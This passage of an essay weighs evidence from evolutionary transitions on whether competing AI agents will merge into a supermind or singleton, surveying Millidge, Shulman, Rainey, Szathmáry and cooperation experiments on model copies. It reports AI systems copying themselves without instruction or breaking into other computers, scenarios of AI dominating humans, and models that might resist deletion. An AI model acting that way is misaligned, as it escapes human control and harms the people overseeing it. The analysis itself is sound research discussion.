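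A transition also becomes more likely the more time a lineage has. A lineage with a 1 percent chance per million years of making the transition has a 99.3 percent chance of making it within 500 million years, provided it lasts that long and its chance stays the same. But a typical animal species lasts only one to ten million years, so at the same rate its chance is at most about 10 percent. A prediction about a particular population therefore needs to specify a time period.

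The formula also holds only if the populations succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that none of the 500 can make the transition unless the air has enough oxygen, and there is a 50 percent chance that it does. If it does, each population has a 2 percent chance of making the transition. The overall chance for a given population is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one transition falls from 99.3 percent to about 50 percent.

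### Which cases are comparable?

Nobody can directly measure *p* for a single population. The usual substitute is a base rate, which is how often the transition happened in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. But every population belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ enormously.

Of the 119 groups of eukaryotes in Macmillan's survey, 36 (30 percent) include simple multicellular forms and about six (5 percent) include complex ones. These percentages are not the probabilities that a single-celled lineage will become multicellular or evolve a complex body, because a group counts once whether multicellularity arose in it once or, as perhaps in the green algae, 25 times. Larger groups also had more chances, and older groups had more time. Dividing eukaryotes instead into 35 to 55 groups of roughly comparable age would put complex forms in about 9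 to 17 percent of them.

The same problem arises with insects. Joshi and Wiens, in *Does haplodiploidy help drive the evolution of insect eusociality?*, found eusocial species in 15 of 874 families of insects and their close relatives, across five orders. The figures below all describe the same evolutionary history.

| Unit | Count | Share or rate |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 5 of about 30 include eusocial species | 17 percent |
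| Families | 15 of 874 include eusocial species | 1.7 percent |
| Species | Roughly 20,000 of a million named species are eusocial | 2 percent |
| Origins per named species | 16 origins for a million species | 0.0016 percent |

The share of orders is high because a single eusocial species makes its whole order count. The share of species is much higher than the rate of origins because a few origins left many descendants. For example, seven of the 15 families are termites, which all inherited eusociality from one ancestor. The last figure is the closest to the chance that a given lineage becomes eusocial, but many of the origins happened long ago, and nobody knows how many insect species have lived and died out since.

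Rates per million years are no easier to interpret. In the roughly 1.7 billion years since the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, at least 45 lineages have become multicellular, or one every 38 million years on average, and about six have evolved complex bodies, or one every 280 million years. But these origins were not evenly spread over time. *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* describes fossils from near the start of this period and notes that simple forms existed long before complex animals and algae. If complex bodies became possible only a billion years ago, the average wait for one was about 170 million years. These rates also cover all eukaryotes together, so they do not give the chance for any one lineage.

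Eusociality evolved at very different rates in different insect lineages, so the rate in a narrower group is a better guide than the average for all insects. Wilson counted at least seven origins among the 50,000 to 60,000 known species of stinging wasps, ants and bees, but none among more than 70,000 species of parasitoid wasps and their relatives. At the same rate per species, the second group would be expected to have about nine origins. If origins were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 7,000. Wilson attributes the difference to nests. Many stinging wasps build a nest that a helper could defend, whereas parasitoid females travel from prey to prey to lay their eggs. Suresh and Linksvayer also found that haplodiploid lineages became eusocial at 15 to 100 times the rate of others, which is a further reason to distrust a single average, whatever the cause.

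But a narrower class contains fewer cases. Most bark and ambrosia beetles live in dead wood, which soon rots. According to Wilson, a very few species can maintain tunnels in living wood, where one family may remain for up to 37 years. Only one of those species, he reports, is known to be eusocial. Beetles that tunnel in living wood may be the right reference class for another such beetle, but one eusocial species is very little to base an estimate on.

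### How little a small count tells us

The number of times something happens depends partly on luck. A process that averages three events will sometimes produce six, and so will one that averages ten. If the events are independent and happen at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives the range of averages compatible with each count at the usual 95 percent level.

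| Observed count | Lowest compatible average | Highest compatible average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 13.1 |

Bonifacii and colleagues count six origins of superorganisms, though they call their figures "indicative rather than exact". Given that count, the average number of origins could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 if insects evolved many times under the same conditions. An average below 2.2 would produce six or more origins less than one time in 40, and an average above 13.1 would produce six or fewer just as rarely.

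This uncertainty has little effect on the prediction that at least one insect lineage would form a superorganism, since the chance is 89 percent even with an average of 2.2 origins. It matters much more for predicting whether a particular lineage would form one, because the highest estimate of that chance is six times the lowest.

But the six origins were probably not independent, since four of them happened among the wasps, ants and bees. If those four had one shared cause and count as one event, there were three independent events, which is compatible with an average of 0.6 to 8.8 events. At two origins per event, that is about 1 to 18 origins. At the low end of 0.6 events, the chance that any superorganism would evolve is only 46 percent.

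The eukaryotic cell has one known origin, and the highest average number of origins compatible with that count is more than 200 times the lowest. Even this range is too narrow, because nobody could have observed a count of zero.

### Does the winner take everything?

Someone who thinks a merger is inevitable can accept all of this and still argue that one success is enough. Each population may be unlikely to make a transition, but with enough populations, one almost certainly will. If the resulting individual outcompetes everything else, the low odds for the other populations no longer matter. This is a good argument if transitions give such an advantage, which can be checked against what happened after past ones.

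Social insects are the best evidence that, as Wilson writes, "organized groups beat solitaires in competition for resources". He reports that eusocial species made up over three-quarters of insect mass in a 1973 census near Manaus. *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities in Warmer Regions* reports that ants in the leaf litter and dead wood of a Florida forest together weighed more than ten times as much as the other invertebrates there.

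However, the same researchers found no termites at their site in Connecticut, and the vast majority of insect species are still not eusocial. Social insects also took a long time to become common. According to *Fossil amber reveals springtails’ longstanding dispersal by social insects*, termites appear in the fossil record early in the Cretaceous period, which ended 66 million years ago. Yet ants and termites make up no more than 2 percent of the fossil insects and their close relatives at any Cretaceous site. In much younger amber from the Dominican Republic, they make up more than a third. Termites therefore existed for over 70 million years before social insects became this abundant.

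Some social lineages may not outlast their solitary relatives. Spiders have evolved permanent social groups at least 23 times, but all the living social lineages are young, which suggests that older ones died out.

Organisms that did not merge also survived the other transitions. Land plants outweigh all other life, but most major groups of eukaryotes are still entirely single-celled. Cyanobacteria still live freely in the sea, more than 1.5 billion years after one of their relatives became the first plastid. The eukaryotic cell may be a partial exception, because no organism survives from the stages between archaea and eukaryotes. Eukaryotes may have displaced those intermediate forms, but the bacteria and archaea that did not merge are still here.

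The count alone cannot rule out that a future winner would displace all its competitors. Ten obligately multicellular lineages (the low estimate), six superorganisms and four organelles make 20 transitions, and in none of them did the new individuals displace all their unmerged competitors. According to McMaster University's table, a count of zero is compatible with an average of up to 3.7, or about 18 percent per transition. At that rate, the chance of at least one complete takeover in another 20 transitions would be 98 percent. A takeover of all life would also have left no independent observers to record it. But people could probably have evolved without solitary insects, so the survival of those insects is evidence that this problem does not affect.

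A stronger reason for doubt is that large individuals do not outcompete small ones at everything. A tree gets more light by growing tall, but it cannot live in a drop of water or double its numbers in an hour, as some bacteria can. New kinds of individuals also create opportunities for other organisms. Bacteria live in the guts of animals, and springtails have long ridden on ants and termites to reach new places. To displace all other organisms, a new kind of individual would have to be better than them at every way of living, and none has come close to that.

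### Merging until one is left

Even if higher-level individuals took over completely, there would still be many of them. If ants had displaced every other insect, their colonies would still compete with one another. The largest leaf-cutter ant colonies have about ten million workers. If all of the world's 20 quadrillion ants lived in colonies of that size, there would still be about two billion colonies.

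A higher-level individual reproduces as a whole, so a successful one leaves many descendants, which compete with one another. Transitions also depend on this kind of competition, because natural selection can favour more integrated groups only while there are many groups that differ from one another. As their number falls, chance matters more, and selection between groups ends when only one is left. One individual could still destroy or absorb all the others, but that is a different process, and the number of past transitions is weak evidence of how likely it is.

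The new individuals also did not keep merging level after level. Even the most deeply nested organisms are only three levels above simple cells after more than three billion years, and no known organism is made of insect colonies. *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution* (McShea and Changizi, 2003) used a finer scale with steps between these levels. On that scale, new levels appeared at an increasing rate until shortly after the present eon began, about 540 million years ago, but the trend may since have slowed or stopped. Marcot and McShea found that in several groups of organisms, changes towards looser integration were more likely than changes towards tighter integration.

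Perhaps the closest thing to a merger of colonies occurred among the fire ants that people accidentally brought to the United States by the mid-1930s. Each colony had one or a few queens and defended a territory. In the 1970s, Wilson reports, another strain began to replace them. Its colonies have many queens and do not defend territories, apparently because the ants have trouble telling members of other colonies from their own. These ants compete less with their neighbours, but they have not become one larger individual. Having many egg-laying queens lowers the relatedness among a colony's members and leaves more room for conflict.

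## Does the record suggest that competing AI agents will merge?

The history of life gives some reason to expect that copies of one AI model could form tightly unified groups. It gives much less reason to expect agents from rival developers to merge, because unrelated organisms rarely merged permanently. AI agents differ from organisms in ways that make both outcomes harder to predict.

### The case for a supermind

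The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects AI to create pressure towards another transition. In a September 2026 essay that he labels "wildly speculative", he describes many AI minds becoming parts of a larger "supermind".

His argument starts from a limit on human organisations. A ruler who wants to conquer a province has to send a general, who may decide to keep it. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. AIs could also exchange their internal representations directly, without putting them into words, and lend each other parts of their minds, as programmers share code libraries. A supermind built this way would contain many specialised subminds that no longer set their own goals or held their own resources, and a submind that resumed pursuing its own goals would be like a cancer.

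Millidge doesn't treat this outcome as certain and asks why evolution never produced one organism that displaced all the others. His main answer is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how many others use it. When a predator does very well, for example, its prey become scarcer and evolve defences, which leaves room for other predators.

Stronger competition doesn't remove this kind of diversity. Suppose a population contains two kinds of agent, A and B. B's success is always 1, and A's is 1.2 − 0.4*x*, where *x* is A's share of the population. A does better than B when its share is below half and worse when it is above half, so the population settles at half of each. Stronger selection only makes it settle sooner. But if greater intelligence raised A's success to 1.5 − 0.4*x*, A would do better than B at any share, and B would disappear.

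Whether a supermind forms therefore depends on whether intelligence gives an advantage of the second kind. It would if a more intelligent agent could copy every strategy of a less intelligent one and add some of its own. Millidge lists three assumptions behind this idea and doubts all of them to some degree:

- Extra intelligence costs little compared with what it gains.
- Success doesn't depend on things that an agent cannot copy, such as already holding a powerful office.
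- General intelligence can do everything that specialised intelligence can.

He also asks what independent minds can do that a supermind could not reproduce internally. If the answer is nothing, and competition is strong enough, independent minds disappear. If they explore ideas that a supermind would miss, some may survive. They may also survive by forming a coalition against the leader, or because competition is too weak to eliminate less efficient agents. Even then, Millidge notes, several superminds could compete with one another.

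Large organisms did not outcompete small ones everywhere, which is a reason to doubt that any one trait is enough to do so. Intelligence may be useful in more situations than size, since humans cannot outrun a tiger but can build a car that does. Yet humans have not displaced bacteria or ants, so even a very large advantage in intelligence has not so far produced a world with one kind of organism.

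### Copies of one mind

An older argument concerns copies of a single mind. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, which are programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Because they are software, an employer could use them in a way that is impossible with people:

1. The employer saves the emulation at a moment when it is rested and at its most productive.
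2. For each short task, the employer starts a fresh copy from the saved state.
3. The employer deletes the copy when the task is done, and uses the freed computing power for the next one.

Shulman estimates that this might multiply output several times. The employer could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Deletion would also prevent copies from developing different values, because none would last long enough.

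All this works best with copies that are willing to die for the group. Shulman calls a group of related emulations that are willing to do this a superorganism. His definition is looser than the biologists', which requires workers that cannot breed. He expects people to keep making copies until an emulation's wage barely covers the computing power it uses. At that point, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid emulations that cared about their own survival. Competition would therefore tend to make superorganisms the majority, unless a global authority prevented it.

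Today's AI agents already resemble this in some ways. A developer runs many copies of a model from one saved file, and a copy often stops when its task is finished. Shulman had to explain why a copy of a human would accept deletion. A trained model may be less likely to resist deletion, since it did not evolve to survive and breed, though training could still give it goals that it could not achieve if deleted.

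However, Shulman does not expect separate superorganisms to fuse. He suggests that they could form a singleton by treaty. This would resemble a world government more than a single organism. Each superorganism would supply copies to joint monitoring teams, which would inspect every territory for violations. The monitors would be regularly reset to an earlier saved state so that they could not take secrets back to their own superorganisms.

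### Other lessons from the same history

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from past transitions. They call the idea of a single, titanic mind "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life rather than better individual brains. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and bureaucracies could do things that no single official understood. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, working in institutions with defined roles like those in a courtroom. Agents would split into copies to work on a hard problem and then recombine the results.

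A plural society of minds could itself be a higher-level individual. An animal body can contain trillions of cells of many kinds and still be one animal, because its cells depend on one another and rarely conflict. Evans and colleagues also rely on language and writing as examples, but these are not transitions in the narrower sense that Okasha and Herron use.

Some of their evidence even supports Millidge's case. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce internal debates between different points of view, and that these debates make the models more accurate. If one model can produce such debates by itself, there is less to gain from keeping separate minds.

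Other researchers expect groups of AI agents to act as one agent, which is a weaker claim than saying they will undergo a transition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes "Group Agents", such as fully automated corporations, that developers might design or that might emerge from markets. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that several simple systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has. A group of AI agents could act as one without becoming a higher-level individual, just as a company has goals of its own even though its employees can resign and work elsewhere.

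Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg consider a merger between humans and AI, rather than one among AI agents. In a 2025 article summarised by the Santa Fe Institute, they suggest that AI might become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", with humans as its subcomponents. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* adds that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI.

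In 2026, Rainey set out three ways in which humans and AI might become more closely joined:

- AI systems that do not reproduce could become so important to human life that people succeed or fail depending on how well they work with them.
- AI systems could reproduce and evolve by themselves, and then form partnerships with humans, much as a bacterium and an archaeon did in the first eukaryotic cells.
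- Each child could receive an AI system derived from the ones its parents used, so that families would pass on the human and the AI together.

Rainey thinks current language models roughly fit the first description. That is not enough for a transition, which requires the combination of human and AI to reproduce and pass on its traits. If that happened, humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. None of the three possibilities requires one AI agent to merge with another.

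Szathmáry has also applied the idea of transitions to AI, in a 2026 article with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels. According to the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, AI that can evolve may be the start of a "Life 2.0". In an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns that without regulation such AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". Szathmáry's definition of a transition includes new ways of storing and passing on information, so AI could meet it even if no agents merged.

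### Would a merger be inevitable?

None of these writers asserts that competing AI agents are bound to merge, but some have made or discussed stronger claims about related matters. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), an introduction to research on systems that keep producing novelty, reports that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry thought the known transitions could easily not have happened. It also mentions an alternative view, that whether any particular transition happens is a matter of chance, but it is "inevitable in open-ended evolution" that some will. On that view, mergers will occur, but not necessarily among AI agents.

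The futurist John Smart sounds more certain in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*. He writes that people and their AIs are now creating "nothing less than a new symbiotic evolutionary developmental transition on Earth". But Smart, like Rainey, is writing about humans joining with AI.

A more general argument for inevitability is that a singleton may be a state the world can enter but never leave, a possibility Millidge raised in an earlier talk. If so, the world will probably end up there eventually, however small the chance in any one decade. A 1 percent chance per decade becomes a 63 percent chance over 1,000 years and more than 99.99 percent over 10,000.

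The argument fails if the chance of a singleton forming shrinks fast enough. For example, if the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every decade, the total never exceeds 2 percent, even over unlimited time. The argument also fails if singletons can break up. If the chance of breaking up in any decade equals the chance of forming, the world will spend about half its time without a singleton. Millidge himself expects that parts of a supermind around distant stars could drift away from it, because messages between them would take years or longer. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that agents merge, because a world government would also count as a singleton.

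### Kin and strangers

The biological evidence for merging is strongest for organisms that barely compete with one another. In Fisher and colleagues' comparison, only clonal lineages evolved obligate multicellularity. Copies of one AI model, run by one developer, are the closest equivalent to a clonal group.

Agents from rival developers are more like unrelated partners. Bacteria live inside many other organisms, but biologists know of only four cases in which a bacterium became an organelle. The merger argument is about competing agents, so this comparison is usually the relevant one, though it is less favourable to merging.

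Rival agents may even have less reason to merge than a bacterium and its host, which can each do something the other cannot. The leading AI models are general-purpose systems with many of the same abilities. In this respect, agents from different developers resemble unrelated slime-mould cells, which have the same abilities and no kinship to limit conflict. An agent with a rare skill would be a more attractive partner, but its developer could sell access to the skill, so the buyer would not need to merge with it.

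### How AI agents differ from organisms

The two kinds of group also respond differently to the conditions that affected past transitions.

| Condition | Effect on copies of one model | Effect on rival developers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Makes merging more likely if the copies share goals | None |
| Training against conflict | Makes merging more likely | Small, unless the developers cooperate |
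| Reproduction of whole groups | Makes merging more likely | Similar, but needs access to both developers' models |
| Mutual dependence | Currently low, which makes merging less likely | Also low |
| Design with foresight | Depends on what the developer wants | Makes merging less likely while developers want to stay independent |
| Number and speed of tries | Makes merging more likely, but by less than the number of agents suggests | Similar, with only a few developers to combine |

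Identical AI agents can have conflicting interests. Cells in a body have a common interest because they share genes, but two copies of an AI model may work for a buyer and a seller, each instructed to get the best price. They then conflict as much as two different models would. Copies have a common interest if their goals refer to the same outcome, such as the success of one company, or if training rewards each copy for what all of them achieve. A developer can arrange either condition, but has to do so deliberately.

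Developers can also train agents not to fight. Suppressing competitors was often a minor factor in past transitions, but a developer has more control than an ant colony does, because it can inspect a misbehaving copy, change it or restart it from an earlier version. However, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that developers have to judge complex AI systems mainly by their behaviour, as breeders judge animals, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Training agents to cooperate within one company also does little to reduce their conflict with a competitor's agents, and may make each side a more effective opponent if the companies are fighting over the same customers.

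Selection can favour more integrated groups only if whole groups leave descendants that resemble them. Most simple groups of cells had to evolve a way of doing this, but an engineer can easily copy a team of software agents with their roles, instructions and memories in place. Rainey suggests that businesses could start to reproduce this way. They already vary and compete, but they ordinarily don't have offspring. If AI systems held a company's routines and accumulated knowledge, someone could copy those systems into a new setting, where they would recruit new people and produce a similar company. Schönfeldt proposes a similar route in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*.

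Individual AI systems can already reproduce to some extent. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Such copying could start a population that evolves without human control, but it doesn't necessarily lead to merging. Free-living bacteria have always copied themselves, and most of their descendants are still free-living.

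AI agents differ most from the parts of an individual in how little they depend on each other. A liver cell can do very little alone, but a copy of a general-purpose model can usually do any task that the other copies can. Such a copy is more like a cell of snowflake yeast, which can leave its cluster and start another. All AI agents depend on chips, electricity and people, but these shared needs do not make them depend on each other.

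Agents could become more dependent on one another if they shared parts of their minds, as Millidge expects, because a part with only one skill would be useless by itself. But Millidge also observes that general systems have gained ground on specialised ones in recent years, contrary to his earlier prediction. Engineers can also quickly restore a lost ability from a backup, whereas a mitochondrion cannot regain the genes its ancestors lost over a billion years ago.

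Human foresight could help or prevent a merger of AI agents. Natural selection cannot favour a group for being useful later, so each intermediate stage has to do well enough to survive. A company can fund a merger of two AI systems even if the merger loses money for years, which makes some mergers possible that evolution could hardly ever have produced. But a company can also foresee losing control of its product and refuse to merge it, and governments can prohibit mergers that they consider dangerous.

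Müller and colleagues distinguish two settings in which AI might evolve. In the first, people choose which systems to copy, as a breeder does with dogs. In the second, which they compare to an ecosystem, AI systems reproduce without human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that the second would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is. They reply that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI system can evolve enough to need controls.

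The distinction also affects how far the history of life applies. Where AI evolves without control, competition would shape the results much as it did among organisms. But if people choose which systems to copy and combine, whether the systems merge will depend mostly on what those people want, and counts of ancient transitions will be little help in predicting it.

AI agents may also get many more tries at merging than organisms did, and get them much faster. Evans and colleagues expect trillions of agents, and software copies itself far more quickly than bacteria divide. But copies are not independent tries. If each of a million agents had an independent one-in-a-million chance of starting a merger, the chance that at least one would is 63 percent. If all million are copies that would respond in the same way, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is still one in a million. Real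 agents fall between these cases, because copies receive different instructions and accumulate different memories. More tries also mainly support the prediction that some agents somewhere will merge, which was already the easier part of the merger argument to defend.

### Can software merge where organisms cannot?

The rarity of mergers between unrelated organisms may be a poor guide to whether AI agents will merge. A cat and a dog cannot combine their genomes, but an engineer can train one model on the outputs of two others, or average the two models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. Two agents might even rewrite their goals and become a single agent with a shared goal.

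Organisms are less restricted than this contrast implies. Bacteria often acquire genes from distantly related bacteria, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that an AI could similarly look for useful code elsewhere and add it to its own. But bacteria have exchanged genes for billions of years and are still separate organisms, so sharing parts, even very useful ones, does not make two agents into one.

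Some ways of combining models also work best between related models. Averaging weights usually requires two models that started from the same parent and have the same structure. Separately trained models may store the same ability in different places, so a simple average of their weights tends to produce nonsense. Training a new model on the outputs of both avoids this problem, but the original two can keep running unchanged.

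Merging goals is the most important possibility, because it would remove the conflict that limits groups of unrelated organisms. Suppose agents A and B control 60 and 40 percent of some resource, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it. If each kept its share of the remainder, A would have 48 percent of the original amount and B would have 32 percent. If they instead merged into one agent that devoted 60 percent of the resource to A's goal and 40 percent to B's, both goals would do better than after a fight.

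But A and B would do equally well by signing a treaty to keep their current shares and not fight. Merging is better only if they cannot enforce a treaty, or if the merged agent could do something that two cooperating agents could not. Technologies that make merging easier, such as fast communication and the ability to inspect another agent's code, would also make treaties and trade easier. Millidge concedes that it is unclear which effect would be larger.

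A merger may also require more trust than a treaty does. Each agent has to verify that the other has given up its old goal and has not hidden a copy of its former self. A software company would almost certainly keep a backup, which an archaeon's partner could not do. Mergers between rivals are therefore much more feasible in software than among organisms, but also much easier to fake or undo. The argument still lacks a reason for rivals to prefer merging to trading.

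### Experiments with AI agents

If copies of a model behaved like clones, they should cooperate more when they know they are dealing with copies. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this with a two-player game of 20 rounds. In each round, the players received 10 points apiece and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally between the players.

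Each point a player contributes therefore returns 0.8 points to that player and gives 0.8 to the other. The contributor loses 0.2 points per point contributed, so a player who cares only about its own score in that round should contribute nothing. But if both contribute everything, each finishes the round with 16 points, compared with 10 if neither contributes. By the logic of Hamilton's rule, with a benefit of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, a player should contribute if it values the other's points at more than a quarter of its own. An agent that valued a copy's points as highly as its own would easily meet this condition.

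In the first two experiments, Long and Teplica paired different models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also instructed each model to put the common good first, to put its own score first, or simply to play. For each pair, they ran 100 games of each of the nine combinations of instructions under both descriptions of the opponent.

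In the second experiment, the models received reworded instructions and were no longer reminded in every round whom they were playing or asked to explain their choices. The table gives the average change in points contributed per round when a model believed it was playing itself.

| Model | First experiment, both told to put the common good first | First experiment, both told to be selfish | Second experiment, both told to put the common good first | Second experiment, both told to be selfish |
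|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, telling the models that they faced themselves made selfish players more generous and public-spirited players less so. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were responding to an opponent as capable as themselves. This effect is a weak substitute for kinship because it depends so much on wording. In the second experiment, the effects were much smaller and some changed direction. Long and Teplica describe the difference between the experiments as slight, but for two selfish players the average change fell from 2.7 points to about −0.1.

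In the third experiment, four real copies of the same model played together with the same instructions, for 50 games under each condition. With four players, a contributed point returns only 0.4 to each of them. The contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them, so cooperation requires a player to value the others' points more than half as much as its own.

Here, cooperation increased more often when models were told that they were playing copies. When instructed to put the common good first, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if told about the copies, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. Selfish copies of Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 more, but selfish copies of Llama 4 stopped cooperating earlier, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The difference was significant in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and instructions.

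The third experiment shows that some models treat known copies differently from unnamed agents, but it had no mixed groups, so it could not show whether four copies cooperate better than four different models. The models are also well behind today's, and the points had no consequences outside the game. A closer test of the merger argument, equivalent to the long-running yeast experiment, would make teams of copies compete with mixed teams, copy each successful team as a whole, and check whether its members gradually lost the ability to work alone.

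Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative. Long and Teplica describe a 2025 experiment by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which seven models played a similar game for 15 rounds. Models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, often kept their points, while the others mostly cooperated.

Putting many agents in contact is not enough to unite them either. *Superminds Test* (2026) gave agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, tasks that involved reasoning together, combining scattered information or simply interacting. As a group, the agents did no better at hard reasoning than a single leading model. They rarely combined what different members knew, and often failed even trivial tasks that required coordination. Most posts received no reply. But members of a social network gain little from working as a unit, so agents with a joint task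 might do better.

*The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a group of agents sharing a workspace developed its own conventions, projects and assignments. These outlasted the individual agents, and later members considered them when deciding what to do, although some disobeyed. *The Hermon Moment* interprets the group as a higher-level entity. Like an animal body, which survives the replacement of most of its cells, the group outlasted its members. But chess clubs and companies do too, and nobody counts their formation as a transition in individuality.
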